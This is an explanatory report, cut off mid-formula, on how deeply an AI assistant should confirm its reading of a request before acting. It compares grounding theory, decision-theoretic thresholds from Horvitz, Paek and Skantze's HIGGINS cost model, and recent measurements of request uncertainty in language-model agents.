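# How much an AI assistant should confirm before it acts: matching confirmation to the stakes

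## What it means to confirm understanding

An AI assistant that takes requests in ordinary language has to interpret each request before it can act, and it sometimes misinterprets them. Confirmation is anything the assistant does to let the user see and correct its interpretation. It can range from nothing at all to writing out the whole task and waiting for the user to agree. The choice matters most for agents, which are AI systems that answer questions and also use tools to send messages, change files, and make or cancel reservations. If an agent misreads a request, the user can lose a reservation or a file.

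Suppose a user types "cancel Friday's booking and tell the team". Her calendar has two bookings for Friday, a meeting room at 10 a.m. and a restaurant table at 7 p.m. She means the room, but the assistant thinks she means the restaurant. Its reply can confirm its understanding at any of four depths.

| Depth | What the assistant writes | If the user does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | "Done." | The table is already gone and the email is out |
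| Implicit confirmation | "Cancelling the restaurant table for Friday at 7 p.m. and emailing your project team." | The cancellation goes ahead |
| Explicit confirmation | "Do you want me to cancel the restaurant table for Friday at 7 p.m.?" | Nothing happens |
| Full confirmation | "You want to call off Friday's dinner and let everyone know. I'm assuming you mean the restaurant table at 7 p.m. and not the meeting room, and that the team is the five people on your project, not the department. I'll cancel the table, then email the five to say the dinner is off, without suggesting a new date. Shall I start?" | Nothing happens |

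With no confirmation, the assistant acts on its reading of the request without stating it. If it cancels a booking and replies only "Done", the user can't tell which booking it cancelled. The label "implicit" is slightly misleading, because an implicit confirmation states the reading openly and leaves only the invitation to object unstated. An explicit confirmation asks the user to say yes or no to one reading or one action. The example in the table doesn't check who "the team" is, so a user who says yes could still find that the email went to forty people in her department. A full confirmation covers the goal, the limits, the assumptions and the planned steps together.

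Implicit and explicit confirmation differ in how the assistant treats silence. Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, describes HIGGINS, a spoken dialogue system that guided pedestrians through a simulated city. The system always treated an interpretation it had merely mentioned as correct unless the user objected, and one it had asked about as incorrect unless the user confirmed it.

Researchers use different names for the same kinds of confirmation. When a HIGGINS user says "I can see a red building", Skantze gives the system four possible responses. It can accept (move straight on to the next question), display (say "Ok, a red building" and then ask the next question), clarify (ask "A red building?") or reject (ask "What did you say?"). Many dialogue researchers call display and clarify implicit and explicit verification, and this report calls them implicit and explicit confirmation.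 Skantze's "clarify" is a yes-or-no check on a reading the system already has, which most people would not call a clarifying question. His list does not include restating a whole task, which this report calls "full confirmation".

### Grounding

The standard account of how people check understanding comes from the psychology of language. In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) pointed out that existing theories of conversation did not account for misunderstandings that nobody notices. Those theories held that a speaker adds to the common ground, the things both parties take for granted, just by uttering the right sentence, or at most that the content is added unless somebody signals trouble. Suppose Ann says "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may think she means Diane, or that Connie is leaving her husband. If neither of them notices the mistake,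 their beliefs about what they share will diverge.

Clark and Schaefer use the term "grounding" for the process that prevents this. The speaker presents an utterance, the partner gives some evidence of having understood it, and the two continue until both believe that the partner has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Brennan (1991) stress in *Grounding in Communication* that most people look for positive evidence of understanding, not just the absence of complaints, because otherwise they would often accept things they had little reason to accept.

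Clark and Schaefer sort evidence of understanding into five kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest: continued attention, moving on to a fitting next remark, an acknowledgement such as a nod or "uh huh", a demonstration of what one has understood, such as a paraphrase, and a verbatim repetition of the speaker's words. A nod or a paraphrase is itself a signal that the other person has to understand and accept, so the exchange could in principle go on forever. Clark and Schaefer answer that people expect each acceptance to need weaker evidence than the one before, so the chain rarely runs past two or three rounds. In one of their transcripts, a speaker gives a book number, "F six two"; the partner repeats it, the speaker says yes, and the partner says thanks and moves on.

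This account draws on a corpus of casual British conversations, secretly recorded in and around universities. The corpus is good evidence of how people establish that they have been understood, but it does not measure how many misunderstandings this prevents, and all the speakers are human.

The four depths of confirmation fit the list of five kinds of evidence fairly well, with two complications. An assistant that simply acts is giving the second kind, the fitting next move. This works well between people, because the next move is usually more talk and a wrong answer takes a sentence or two to correct. But an agent's next move is the cancellation itself, so the user learns of the misreading only after she has lost the table.

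The other complication is that verbatim repetition, which ranks highest, would be nearly useless here. "Cancelling Friday's booking and telling the team" repeats the user's own words, which could refer to either the room or the restaurant. Repetition suits telephone numbers and surnames, where the danger is mishearing. Clark and Schaefer distinguish hearing an utterance correctly from understanding what the speaker meant, and mishearing is mostly not a problem with a typed request. To show how it interpreted the request, the assistant has to add something the user did not say, such as "the restaurant table" or "7 p.m."

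### Why the evidence should grow with the stakes

The grounding criterion requires enough understanding for the purpose at hand, and the purpose determines how much harm a mistake would do. If the user had only asked what time Friday's booking was and the assistant had answered about the wrong one, she would only have to ask again. If the assistant cancels the wrong booking, the restaurant may give the table away within minutes, and five colleagues may make other plans for the evening. An understanding of the same ambiguous phrase that was sufficient for answering the question is therefore not sufficient for cancelling.

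Clark and Schaefer generalize this conclusion, expecting people to need more evidence of understanding as an utterance grows more complicated or the purpose more demanding. For example, in the British directory enquiries calls that Clark and Brennan cite, customers repeated the number back to the operator more than 70 percent of the time, whereas people don't repeat gossip back to confirm they heard it correctly.

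Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, argues that how much evidence of understanding people need depends on the consequences of a failure. In her example, a man named Don emails a colleague to propose lunch at one. If Don hates being stood up in public, he will want strong evidence that the colleague is coming before he counts the lunch as arranged. If he was going to be at the restaurant bar anyway, he will settle for less. She applies the same reasoning to a voice interface for email. Suppose a user says "Read email messages" and the system interprets "Read" as "Delete". If it replies "I heard you say Delete email messages", the user has good evidence of the error but may not be able to interrupt before the messages disappear. For a command like that, Brennan recommends a question, which gives the user the same information but holds the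 action back until the user answers.

The theory can help determine whether an assistant needs more or less evidence of understanding, but not how much is enough. Choosing a depth of confirmation also requires [estimates of each option's drawbacks](#), which Clark and Schaefer did not attempt.

### Least collaborative effort

Checking also takes effort, which people try to limit. In 1986, Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs proposed the principle of least collaborative effort. As Clark and Brennan state it, participants try to minimise the work that both do from the moment one begins a contribution until both accept it.

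The principle explains why the user wrote such a loose request. She could have typed the time, the room and five names, but it often takes less total effort to say something rough and let the partner ask if it is unclear. The principle also explains why people leave most things unchecked. Clark and Schaefer observe that if people stopped to ground every word, it would take too long to say anything, and if they stopped too seldom, misunderstandings would snowball. People in the recorded conversations settled in between, with a new turn or an acknowledgement after a median of 9 to 13 words. Brennan complains that having to confirm each command to a machine is tiresome, especially when the system is usually right. She and her colleague Eric Hulteen proposed that a system stop echoing commands after a run of successes and start again after a failure.

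The principle of least effort generally works against seeking more evidence of understanding, but it doesn't always favor asking less, because it counts both parties' effort, including the effort of fixing mistakes. A question that takes the user three seconds is worth asking if it saves her a call to the restaurant and an apology to five people, but it wastes her time if the assistant would have been right anyway.

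The effort of confirming also depends on the medium. Saying "okay" takes almost no effort on the telephone, but in a typed exchange it can interrupt the other person. Clark and Brennan find that people try to do more in each turn in email and letters, where handing over the turn takes more effort. An assistant that works while its user is away is probably more like a correspondent than someone on the phone, so one thorough message would be better than four short ones.

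### Misunderstanding and failing to understand

If the calendar had shown no booking for Friday, the assistant would have had a clear sign that it had failed to understand the request, because there would have been nothing to cancel. It gets no such sign when it misunderstands the request and settles on the restaurant, because that booking can be cancelled and every step succeeds.

The recorded conversations contain both. In one, a man asks how much time Norman gets off, and his partner, who didn't catch the question, says "pardon". In another, a speaker asks "who evaluates the property" and is told that it is the surveyor for the building society. He explains that he meant to ask who decides the asking price. The person answering had no reason to say "pardon", because she thought she had understood. The error came to light only because her answer showed him how she had understood the question,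 and only he could tell that she was wrong. When an assistant confirms, it deliberately shows the user its interpretation before acting, so that the user can correct it.

There is also a middle state, doubt. Asked what to do about "this boy", one speaker replies "Duveen?", offering the name he thinks is meant. An assistant that is unsure whether the user means the room or the restaurant can likewise offer its best guess for the user to confirm. But an assistant that confirms only when it is in doubt will never catch the misreadings it is sure of, so this approach depends heavily on how closely its doubts match its actual mistakes.

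Software has long handled the two kinds of failure unequally. Brennan argues that designers commonly assume a system need only report its failures, which leaves users to discover the errors it cannot recognise. In her example, a user named Don tries to copy two files into a directory called "public", which he has forgotten to create. The computer saves the first file under the name "public" and then overwrites it with the second. It shows no error message because both commands were legal. Brennan also declines to speak of "common ground" between a person and a computer because, in her view, only people can be mutually aware of sharing knowledge. The practical part of grounding still applies, though, because the user needs evidence of how the machine has interpreted her request.

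### Confirmations, clarifying questions and approval requests

An assistant may ask the user three kinds of question about Friday, and they are easy to confuse because she has to stop and answer each one.

"Which booking do you mean?" is a clarifying question. It asks for missing information without proposing an interpretation. "The room or the restaurant?" is also a clarifying question, even though it names the candidates, because "yes" would not answer it. "Cancel the restaurant table at seven?" is an explicit confirmation, since the assistant has chosen an interpretation that the user can accept or reject in one word. Explicit confirmation allows a different kind of error, because a user who only has to agree may say yes without looking closely, whereas one who has to supply the answer must think about which booking she meant.

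In *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies*, Skantze had people play the part of a dialogue system, using a set-up that included a speech recogniser. When recognition went badly, they tended to ask a question about the task, to test their guess about the user's situation, rather than say that they had failed to understand. For the Friday request, that question might be "Is the dinner still on?", which checks the interpretation without mentioning the user's words.

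An approval request asks the user to permit a particular action: "Allow the assistant to send an email to five people?" The prompt appears even if her instruction was clear and the assistant understood it correctly, because somebody decided that outgoing email needs permission. Confirming what she meant also doesn't grant permission to act. A user can confirm that she meant the restaurant booking and still refuse to let the assistant cancel it until she has spoken to a client.

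An approval request can catch a misunderstanding only if its wording shows how the system interpreted the instruction. Brennan's example is the prompt "Overwrite file: public?", which later versions of the DOS operating system would have shown Don at his second copy. Don could see from it that the action would destroy something, and that what he took for a directory is a file. "Allow access to your calendar?" would not show the Friday user which booking is about to be removed or who will be notified. Brennan adds that Don avoids the error only if he does not answer with an automatic "yes".

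### What the choice depends on

Four quantities determine how deep a confirmation should go. The first is the chance of error, here the probability that the assistant has picked the wrong booking or team. The second is the stakes, meaning the harm done if the assistant acts on the misunderstanding, including how hard that harm is to undo and who bears it. The third is friction, the time, effort, interruption and annoyance that the confirmation causes the user even when the assistant understood correctly. The fourth is the chance that the user sees a wrong interpretation and does not correct it. Skantze lists counterparts of the first three as factors in the decision and includes the fourth in his formula for a displayed interpretation. For an implicit confirmation, this fourth quantity is the missed-error rate, the share of wrong interpretations that pass without objection. For an explicit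 or full confirmation, it is the false approval rate, the share to which the user says yes.

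## Calculating which depth of confirmation costs least

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, combines these four quantities into an expected cost for each option. Each option has one cost if the assistant's interpretation is right and another if it is wrong. The expected cost is the sum of these two costs, each multiplied by its probability. The best option has the lowest expected cost.

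Suppose the assistant is 90 percent sure that "Friday's booking" means the restaurant table, that cancelling the wrong booking would take the user half an hour of phone calls to fix, and that answering a question would take her ten seconds. (All three numbers are invented.) Cancelling without asking would then lose her three minutes on average, so the question is worth asking. If the assistant were 99.9 percent sure, the average loss would fall below two seconds, and asking would take longer than it saved. The two options break even when the assistant is wrong once in 180 requests. This calculation assumes that the user always spots the error when the assistant asks, and the result changes a good deal if she doesn't.

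### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) uses expected utility, which is the same calculation with benefits included, to decide when software should offer unrequested help. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft research program that worked alongside the Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something because of it. It could then open her calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

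Horvitz starts with two options, acting and not acting. The user either wants the service or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes, and each gets a utility between zero and one. Acting benefits the user if she wants the service and harms her if she doesn't. The two options have equal expected utility when the probability that she wants the service equals the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit. The program should act when the probability is above that threshold.

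Asking adds a third option with two more outcomes. It is usually a little worse than doing what the user wants and much better than doing something she doesn't want. This table uses invented utilities to show how the thresholds arise.

| What LookOut does | She wants an appointment | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the calendar | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Asks her | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Does nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

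With these values, LookOut should do nothing when the probability that she wants an appointment is below 0.29, ask when it is between 0.29 and 0.80, and open the calendar when it is above 0.80. Horvitz points out that the thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. An unwanted window does more harm when she is concentrating on something else. If that lowers the 0.2 in the table to zero, LookOut should keep asking until the probability reaches 0.86. If she is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the program should start asking at a lower probability.

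LookOut let users set either the utilities or the two thresholds directly. Horvitz observes that thresholds chosen directly still imply a set of utilities. A designer who tells an assistant to ask whenever it is less than 80 percent sure has therefore judged how bad its errors are, perhaps without noticing, and has treated them all as equally bad.

LookOut had to estimate whether the user wanted any help at all. But a user who has just made a request of an assistant wants something, so doing nothing is rarely sensible. The nearest equivalent is to discard the doubtful interpretation and ask her to restate her request.

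### The general rule

Paek and Horvitz (2003), in *On the Utility of Decision-Theoretic Hidden Subdialog*, extend the method to any number of responses and any number of possible situations. Their rule is the principle of maximum expected utility, which tells the system to choose the action *a* with the highest value of

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*h*) × u(*a*, *h*)

Here *h* is one possible state of the world, such as "she means the restaurant". P(*h*) is its probability given everything the system has observed, and u(*a*, *h*) is the utility of taking action *a* when *h* is true. The sum runs over all possible states.

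The stakes enter the calculation through u. Paek and Horvitz compare two yes-or-no questions a system might ask, "Would you like to view the next email message?" and "Would you like a clean install?" If the system mishears "no" as "yes" to the email question, the user sees a message she did not want and moves on. If it makes the same mistake about the clean install, it reinstalls her operating system, and the harm is serious and almost irreversible. Even if the system is equally confident that it heard "yes" both times, the rule will make it check the second answer much more readily.

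Paek and Horvitz got the numbers the rule needs by asking people. In DeepListener, their system for spoken commands, a designer or user moved sliders on one screen to rate each possible response to each thing the speaker might have meant. On another screen, they set how quickly repeated questions become annoying. In the example Paek and Horvitz give, the first three attempts at repair hardly bother the user, but after that her frustration climbs steeply.

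Earlier work by Paek and Horvitz shows that the wording of a question also affects its cost. In *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding* (1999), they asked 104 people to imagine a receptionist who had not understood them and to rate possible replies. People clearly preferred "I'm sorry, can you repeat that?" to "I'm sorry, I need more information." Paek and Horvitz suggest that the second reply implies more work for the person answering. Because these are ratings of an imagined scene, they rank the replies but don't give a cost that a designer could put into the formula.

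The same paper describes how a system can choose which question to ask. For each candidate question, the system calculates how good its best action would be after each possible answer, then averages the results. The gain over acting now is the value of the information, and a question is worth asking only if that value exceeds the cost of asking. In a demonstration of the prototype, the Bayesian Receptionist, a user stumbles through "how do I get to building 25?" The system rates a request for a shuttle as slightly more likely than a request for directions, and it asks "Did you want directions?" because the answer would distinguish between the two.

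### Measuring the costs from real conversations

Skantze wanted to derive costs from recorded conversations rather than from a designer's judgement. By Skantze's account, Bohus and Rudnicky had already estimated the costs of errors from dialogue data in 2001 and found that accepting a wrong interpretation had a higher cost than rejecting a right one. In 2005 they estimated the costs separately for each stage of a dialogue and found that the best policy at many stages was to accept everything. But they compared only acceptance and rejection, so their method could not determine when to ask.

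Skantze's data came from 16 native speakers of Swedish, who produced 2,007 utterances while using the HIGGINS guide to navigate its simulated city. HIGGINS is not given the user's location, so it has to infer it from what she describes before directing her to her destination.

Skantze measured cost as the total number of syllables spoken by the user and the system, which let him compare a short question with a long detour caused by a misunderstanding. This total also predicted users' satisfaction with the system better than the other measures of efficiency he tried, and accounted for about 62 percent of the variation in their ratings. On the curve he fitted to the data, a conversation twice as long scored about 1.5 points lower on a scale from 0 to 6.

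The table gives the cost of each of the four responses. M is the number of extra syllables a misunderstanding adds to the conversation, R is the number needed to get the same information again, and *s* is the length of the system's confirmation.

| System's response | Cost if the interpretation is right | Cost if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmation (accept) | 0 | M |
| Implicit confirmation (display) | *s* + 0.1 | *s* + 1.2 + 0.82 × M |
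| Explicit confirmation (clarify) | *s* + 1.4 + 0.33 × R | *s* + 2.1 |
| Asking afresh (reject) | R | 0 |

The expected cost of a response is its cost if the assistant is right times the probability of being right, plus its cost if the assistant is wrong times the probability of being wrong.

The small constants are the average number of syllables in users' replies. The 0.82 is the missed-error rate, the share of wrong interpretations that users let pass when HIGGINS displayed them. Each misunderstanding they let pass then cost as much as if the system had said nothing. The 0.33 is the share of correct interpretations that users failed to confirm when HIGGINS asked about them. HIGGINS treated anything unconfirmed as wrong, so it discarded these interpretations and had to collect the information again.

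The model assigns no cost to asking afresh when the interpretation is wrong, even though the system still lacks the right information. Skantze explains that all four responses share the cost of getting that information, so adding it to each would not change their order. This does not hold when a user supplies the right answer while rejecting the wrong one. If the system asks "Red?" and she says "No, green", it gets the missing word at once. Skantze acknowledges that the model therefore somewhat overstates the cost of both kinds of confirmation.

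### Three phrases and their thresholds

Skantze considers how sure HIGGINS should be of the important word in each of three phrases it might have heard: "I can see a mailbox", "I can see a two storey building" and "I want to go to an ATM".

For the first two, the costs depend on how much the phrase narrows down the user's position. Mailboxes are rare in the simulated city, so hearing of one rules out 78.2 percent of her possible locations. An average piece of information rules out 33.6 percent and takes 15 syllables to obtain. It would take about 3.7 average pieces to narrow the search as much as the mailbox does, so R is about 55.8 syllables. Two-storey buildings are common, so hearing of one rules out only 11.8 percent of locations, and R is 4.6 syllables.

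If the system wrongly accepts either phrase, it may rule out the place where the user is standing. They then have to start locating her again, which takes an average of 97 syllables. Skantze assumes the chance of this equals the share of locations the phrase rules out. M is therefore about 75.9 syllables for the mailbox (97 × 0.782) and 11.4 for the two-storey building.

A wrong destination is much worse, because the system may not discover the mistake until it has guided the user to a cash machine she did not ask for. Skantze uses his recordings to estimate M at 261.6 syllables for "ATM", and he sets R at the average of 15.

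He graphs the results. Solving his formulas for the points where the lines cross gives these ranges for the probability that the system heard correctly.

| What the system heard | Ask afresh | Explicit confirmation | Implicit confirmation | No confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "two storey" | below 0.71 | never cheapest | never cheapest | above 0.71 |
| "mailbox" | below 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.76 | 0.76 to 0.83 | above 0.83 |
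| "ATM" | below 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.965 | never cheapest | above 0.965 |

So if HIGGINS is 90 percent sure of what it heard, it should accept the mailbox and the two-storey building without comment but ask the user to confirm the ATM. For "ATM" at that probability, silent acceptance adds 26.2 syllables on average, implicit confirmation 24.7, asking afresh 13.5 and explicit confirmation 8.9. A single confidence threshold for all three phrases would lead to the wrong choice for at least one of them.

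It is never worth asking the user to confirm that the building has two storeys, because the information has so little value. Asking "Two?" and waiting for the reply takes about as many syllables as finding out something else about the user's surroundings, so the system should either accept what it heard or discard it. An assistant that only partly hears a minor preference could reasonably do the same.

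Thresholds of 0.83 and 0.965 mean that HIGGINS can tolerate a 17 percent chance of being wrong about the mailbox but only 3.5 percent about the cash machine. When an error adds far more syllables than asking does, the tolerable chance of error is roughly the syllables added by asking divided by those added by the error. If a wrong destination added ten times as many syllables, 2,616, HIGGINS could accept the destination silently only when the chance of error was below about 0.36 percent.

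Such a high threshold requires a very good estimate of the probability, and overestimating it does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose HIGGINS estimates a 98 percent probability for "ATM" when the true figure is 90. It accepts silently and loses about 17 syllables on average compared with asking. If it estimates 90 when the true figure is 98, it asks unnecessarily and loses about four. An assistant whose confidence estimates are unreliable should therefore lean towards asking when the stakes are high.

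### When users miss the error

In these calculations, implicit confirmation never takes the fewest syllables on average for two of the three phrases. For "mailbox" it does so only in a narrow range, where it saves an average of less than one syllable compared with saying nothing.

This happens because the missed-error rate is 0.82, so mentioning a wrong destination in passing prevents less than a fifth of the harm. Explicit confirmation prevents all of it, at least in this model, and takes about six more syllables when the system was right.

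Skantze suggests that so many errors got through because users often did not realise HIGGINS was checking its understanding. It confirmed in fragments such as "a red building", which were rare in dialogue systems, and it lacked the intonation a person would use to signal a check. A complete sentence on a screen might work much better, but we would need to measure what users notice to know by how much.

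If users missed only 10 percent of the wrong interpretations displayed to them, the formulas give implicit confirmation the lowest cost for "ATM" when the probability of being right is between about 0.80 and 0.99. For "mailbox", the range would be about 0.25 to 0.97. The 10 percent rate is an assumption, and Skantze did not make this calculation. With the other parameters unchanged, implicit confirmation becomes worthwhile for "ATM" once users miss less than about 66 percent of the wrong interpretations.

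For an agent, the missed-error rate has to include objections that arrive too late. HIGGINS's users could correct it in their next remark, before it had led them far in the wrong direction. If an agent announces a cancellation and carries it out in the same second, the effective missed-error rate is 1, and the user spends time reading an announcement that prevents no errors. The announcement can still help her repair the damage sooner, but the formula doesn't include that benefit. Pausing before the cancellation, or making it easy to reverse, would lower the rate.

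### When users approve the error

In his cost for explicit confirmation, Skantze allows for users who fail to confirm a correct interpretation but assumes that nobody approves a wrong one. This may have been a fair simplification for a pedestrian who hears "ATM?" after asking for something else, but a user who has already clicked through 20 prompts today is less likely to read the next one.

A false approval costs as much as any other misunderstanding, so the model can easily include it. Explicitly confirming a wrong interpretation then costs *s* + 2.1 + *f* × M, where *f* is the false approval rate. The rates below are assumptions chosen to test the model, and the results are not Skantze's.

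If users approved half of the wrong destinations that HIGGINS asked them to confirm, explicit confirmation would never be the most efficient response to "ATM". At a 90 percent probability of being right, it would take an expected 22.0 syllables instead of 8.9, while asking the user to state her destination again would still take 13.5. Asking again would take the fewest syllables whenever the probability was below about 0.95, and above that the system should accept "ATM" silently.

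At a false-approval rate of 10 percent, explicit confirmation costs least only between about 0.85 and 0.96, whereas its range previously began at 0.47. Above a rate of about 36 percent, it never costs least.

Asking again does well here partly because, like any clarifying question, it gives the user nothing to approve by mistake. But the model also makes this response look better than it is, because it leaves out the chance that the system misunderstands the second answer too. A user who has just said "Friday's booking" may well say it again.

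Suppose, finally, that users miss wrong interpretations at the same rate whether the system mentions them or asks about them. Implicit confirmation is then better than explicit at every probability, for any phrase, because it takes less of the user's time and prevents just as many errors. In this model, explicit confirmation is worth the extra time only if it makes users catch more mistakes, which a dialog box can't do unless people read it.

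The result also depends on how many users answer. If every user had answered HIGGINS's questions, so that the share of correct interpretations left unconfirmed fell from 0.33 to zero, and nobody had approved a wrong destination, explicit confirmation would take the fewest syllables on average for "ATM" from about 0.32 to 0.98. Skantze suggests testing full questions such as "did you say red?" against the fragments. The full questions are three syllables longer, but they might save syllables overall if they made more people answer. For "mailbox", reducing the unconfirmed share from 0.33 to an assumed 0.10 would save nearly 13 syllables each time the system had heard correctly.

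### How far the numbers can be trusted

The thresholds are specific to one spoken system and one simulated city. The data came from sixteen people, and the parameters varied considerably among them. Skantze expects the cost functions to apply to other kinds of dialogue, with M and R estimated again for each. An assistant's designer should therefore reuse the method but not the figure of 0.965.

Syllables are a reasonable measure when a misunderstanding leads only to more talking. They can't measure the harm of a lost reservation, a deleted file or an email that embarrasses the user in front of colleagues. They also miss part of the burden of asking, as Skantze concedes. His earlier experiments suggested that users find it frustrating when a system keeps signalling how well it has understood, quite apart from the time this takes. The syllable count therefore understates both the burden of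 asking and the harm of a misunderstanding, and it understates the harm far more when an assistant can act outside the conversation.

The parameters also depend on the policy that produced them. HIGGINS collected its data using thresholds its designers had set by hand, which determined which interpretations it displayed and which it asked about. With the calculated thresholds, it would ask about different ones, users would respond differently, and both the missed-error rate and the thresholds would change. Skantze proposes running the system with the new thresholds, measuring again and recalculating, and he calls his published values the first step in that process. An assistant's parameters would also change if it began asking more often, since people who see more questions may read each one less carefully.

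He had not yet tested the model when he published it. The calculation shows which response has the lowest cost if the cost estimates are right, but nobody had compared HIGGINS using these thresholds with HIGGINS using the hand-set ones. He proposed that comparison as future work.

The model also handles only one doubtful item at a time. Skantze calculates that two doubtful items, such as "red" and "left", involve 4 possible states, 16 combinations of responses and 64 costs. Five items involve 32 states, 1,024 combinations and 32,768 costs. A request to organise a team dinner can easily contain five, so a designer who wants to use the rule for a whole task has to simplify it, for instance by asking about all the items together.

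### Planning beyond the next reply

Skantze's rule chooses the lowest-cost response for each turn separately. It treats the system's best guess as either right or wrong, without tracking what else the user might have meant, and it doesn't account for how asking a question now might help later.

In 2007 Jason Williams and Steve Young proposed a more ambitious method for spoken dialogue, the partially observable Markov decision process. With an ordinary Markov decision process, the system chooses the actions that bring the greatest total reward over the conversation, but the method assumes the state of the conversation is known. With the partially observable version, the system assigns a probability to every possible state and updates these probabilities after each turn.

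For the Friday request, such a system might start with a probability of 0.6 for the restaurant and 0.4 for the room. If the user then mentioned that the projector was broken anyway, the system would raise the probability of the room without having to ask. It could also calculate that asking about the booking first would help it decide which people to email, whereas Skantze's rule would count only how much the question helped with the cancellation.

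Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, describe exact versions of these models as computationally intractable, so practical systems must approximate. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, reports that early work on "toy" dialogue systems confirmed the benefits but ran into problems when researchers applied the method directly. Skantze adds that such methods often train on simulated users, who may not behave like real ones. A system trained on simulated users who always read its questions would learn to rely too much on explicit confirmation.

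The systems of Paek and Horvitz fall in between. They carry probabilities from one turn to the next but choose the best action for each turn separately. Suppose a system recognizes "yes" with low confidence, asks the user to repeat it, and recognizes "yes" with the same low confidence. A fixed threshold would make it ask again, but the two answers together are stronger evidence than either alone and may be enough for it to go ahead. In one recorded session, DeepListener infers that it may have overheard someone else's conversation, then asks the user to repeat a muffled reply, and carries out the task after she agrees a second time in different words.

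Skantze argues that his simpler model makes more assumptions than the planning methods but needs less data and is easier to apply to a new system.

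## How a language model judges whether it has understood

Skantze's rule starts from the probability that the system has understood correctly. A spoken dialogue system can get this probability from its speech recogniser, which scores how likely each guess at the speaker's words is to be right. Developers can check the scores against recordings, because there is usually one right answer about what a speaker said. If the recogniser is right nine times out of ten when its score is 0.9, they can use that score directly in the rule.

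A language model receives the exact words of a typed request, so the only uncertainty is which booking the user means by "Friday's booking". A speech recogniser's confidence score doesn't measure this kind of uncertainty.

A language model calculates a probability for every word it writes, but these probabilities measure how likely the wording is rather than whether the model has understood the request. "The restaurant table" and "your 7 p.m. dinner" can refer to the same booking, so the probability of that booking is split between them. Once the model has written "restaurant", it gives "table" a probability near 1, even if it was unsure about the booking. Matsnev (2026) notes in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that most commercial services don't show developers these probabilities.

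A developer could instead run the request ten times and count how often the model picks the restaurant. This takes ten times as much compute, and it only measures how consistent the model is. A model that picks the restaurant every time may still be wrong about what this user meant.

### Confidence in the action and confidence about the request

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is, but low confidence can have different causes. In Matsnev's example, a shopping agent may report low confidence because the shop sells many similar products, or because the user typed "find me a shirt" without giving a colour or size. Asking the user a question helps much more in the second case, but a single confidence score doesn't show which case applies.

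High confidence can also mislead, because an assistant can be sure that an action will work and still have misunderstood the request. It may be correctly sure that its command will cancel the restaurant table when the user meant the meeting room. If there is a 60 percent chance that the user means the restaurant and a 95 percent chance that the cancellation will go through, the chance of doing what the user wanted is 0.6 × 0.95, or 57 percent. An assistant that reports only the 95 percent will rarely see a reason to ask.

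### Asking the model how complete the request is

Matsnev makes the model report the two separately. At every step of a task, the agent writes down four things in this order:

1. its reasoning about the situation
2. its request uncertainty *u*, from 0 to 1, with an explanation
3. the action it proposes
4. its action confidence *c*, from 0 to 1, with an explanation

The rule is then to ask the user for clarification if *u* ≥ θ, where θ is normally 0.5, and otherwise to carry out the action. The prompt defines three points on the scale for *u*. At 0, the request has exactly one correct solution. At 0.5, it leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has an unstated preference. At 1, critical details are missing. The prompt also instructs the model to consider whether a real user would be happy with any of the valid options.

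The agent might report *u* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.95 for "cancel Friday's booking", and would then have to ask. It might report the same *c* but *u* = 0 for "cancel the 7 p.m. table", and go ahead. The model has to judge the request before it proposes an action so that the judgement can influence what it does.

To test the method, Matsnev adapted two sets of tasks. In WebShop, an agent searches a simulated online store and buys a product that fits an instruction. In ALFWorld, it does household chores in a text simulation, such as putting a clean mug on a desk. Matsnev made half the requests incomplete. He deleted attributes such as "black" or "leather" from the shopping instructions, and either the object or the destination from the chores ("put a mug somewhere"). An agent that asked about an incomplete request received the full version and carried on.

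Five language models each attempted about 100 tasks per set with each method. Two older prompting methods, included for comparison, have the model give a single confidence score, and one also keeps past scores in the agent's history. The table gives averages over the five models. F1 combines the share of the agent's questions that were warranted with the share of incomplete requests it asked about, and 1 is a perfect score. The last row was calculated for comparison.

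| Method | F1, shopping | Right decisions, shopping | F1, chores | Right decisions, chores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single confidence score | 0.18 | 32% | 0.39 | 58% |
| Single score, kept in history | 0.21 | 29% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Separate request uncertainty | 0.46 | 49% | 0.68 | 68% |
| Asking every time | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty works clearly better than using a single score. But on the shopping tasks, the agents were right about as often as they would have been by chance, and an agent that asked about everything would have had a higher F1. The agents also differed widely, which the averages don't show. GLM-4.7 asked questions on 83 percent of the incomplete shopping requests, and GPT-5.1 on 11 percent. The method was informative on the chores, where GPT-5.1 made the right decision 76 percent of the time.

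The threshold greatly affects how often some models ask. When Matsnev raised it to 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked about fewer than 4 percent of the incomplete chores, down from 48 percent. A designer can't choose a threshold for one model and reuse it with another.

The extra reporting also seems to make agents slightly worse at the task. The average success rate fell from 28.6 percent with the simplest method to 27.0 percent with separate scores, across all models and tests, including versions with no deleted details. In runs that failed only under the new method, Matsnev found that agents reasoned back and forth at length about whether the request was complete, then reasoned little about the action.

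Neither number can go into Skantze's formula as it stands. A *u* of 0.5 means that the user probably has an unstated preference, which is different from a 50 percent chance of misreading her. The action confidence is meant as a likelihood of progress, but it was too high for every method on every test. Matsnev concludes that it can rank an agent's attempts from more to less promising but needs correcting before anyone reads it as a probability. As the calculation for "ATM" showed, overconfidence is the worse mistake when the harm is large.

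### Scoring a question by how much it would reveal

A high *u* tells the assistant that something is missing, but not which question would supply it. Expected information gain, an idea from the statistical design of experiments, scores the question itself. It is the amount by which the user's answer should reduce the assistant's uncertainty about her goal:

Gain(*Q*) = H(*G*) − Σ P(*A*) × H(*G* after *A*)

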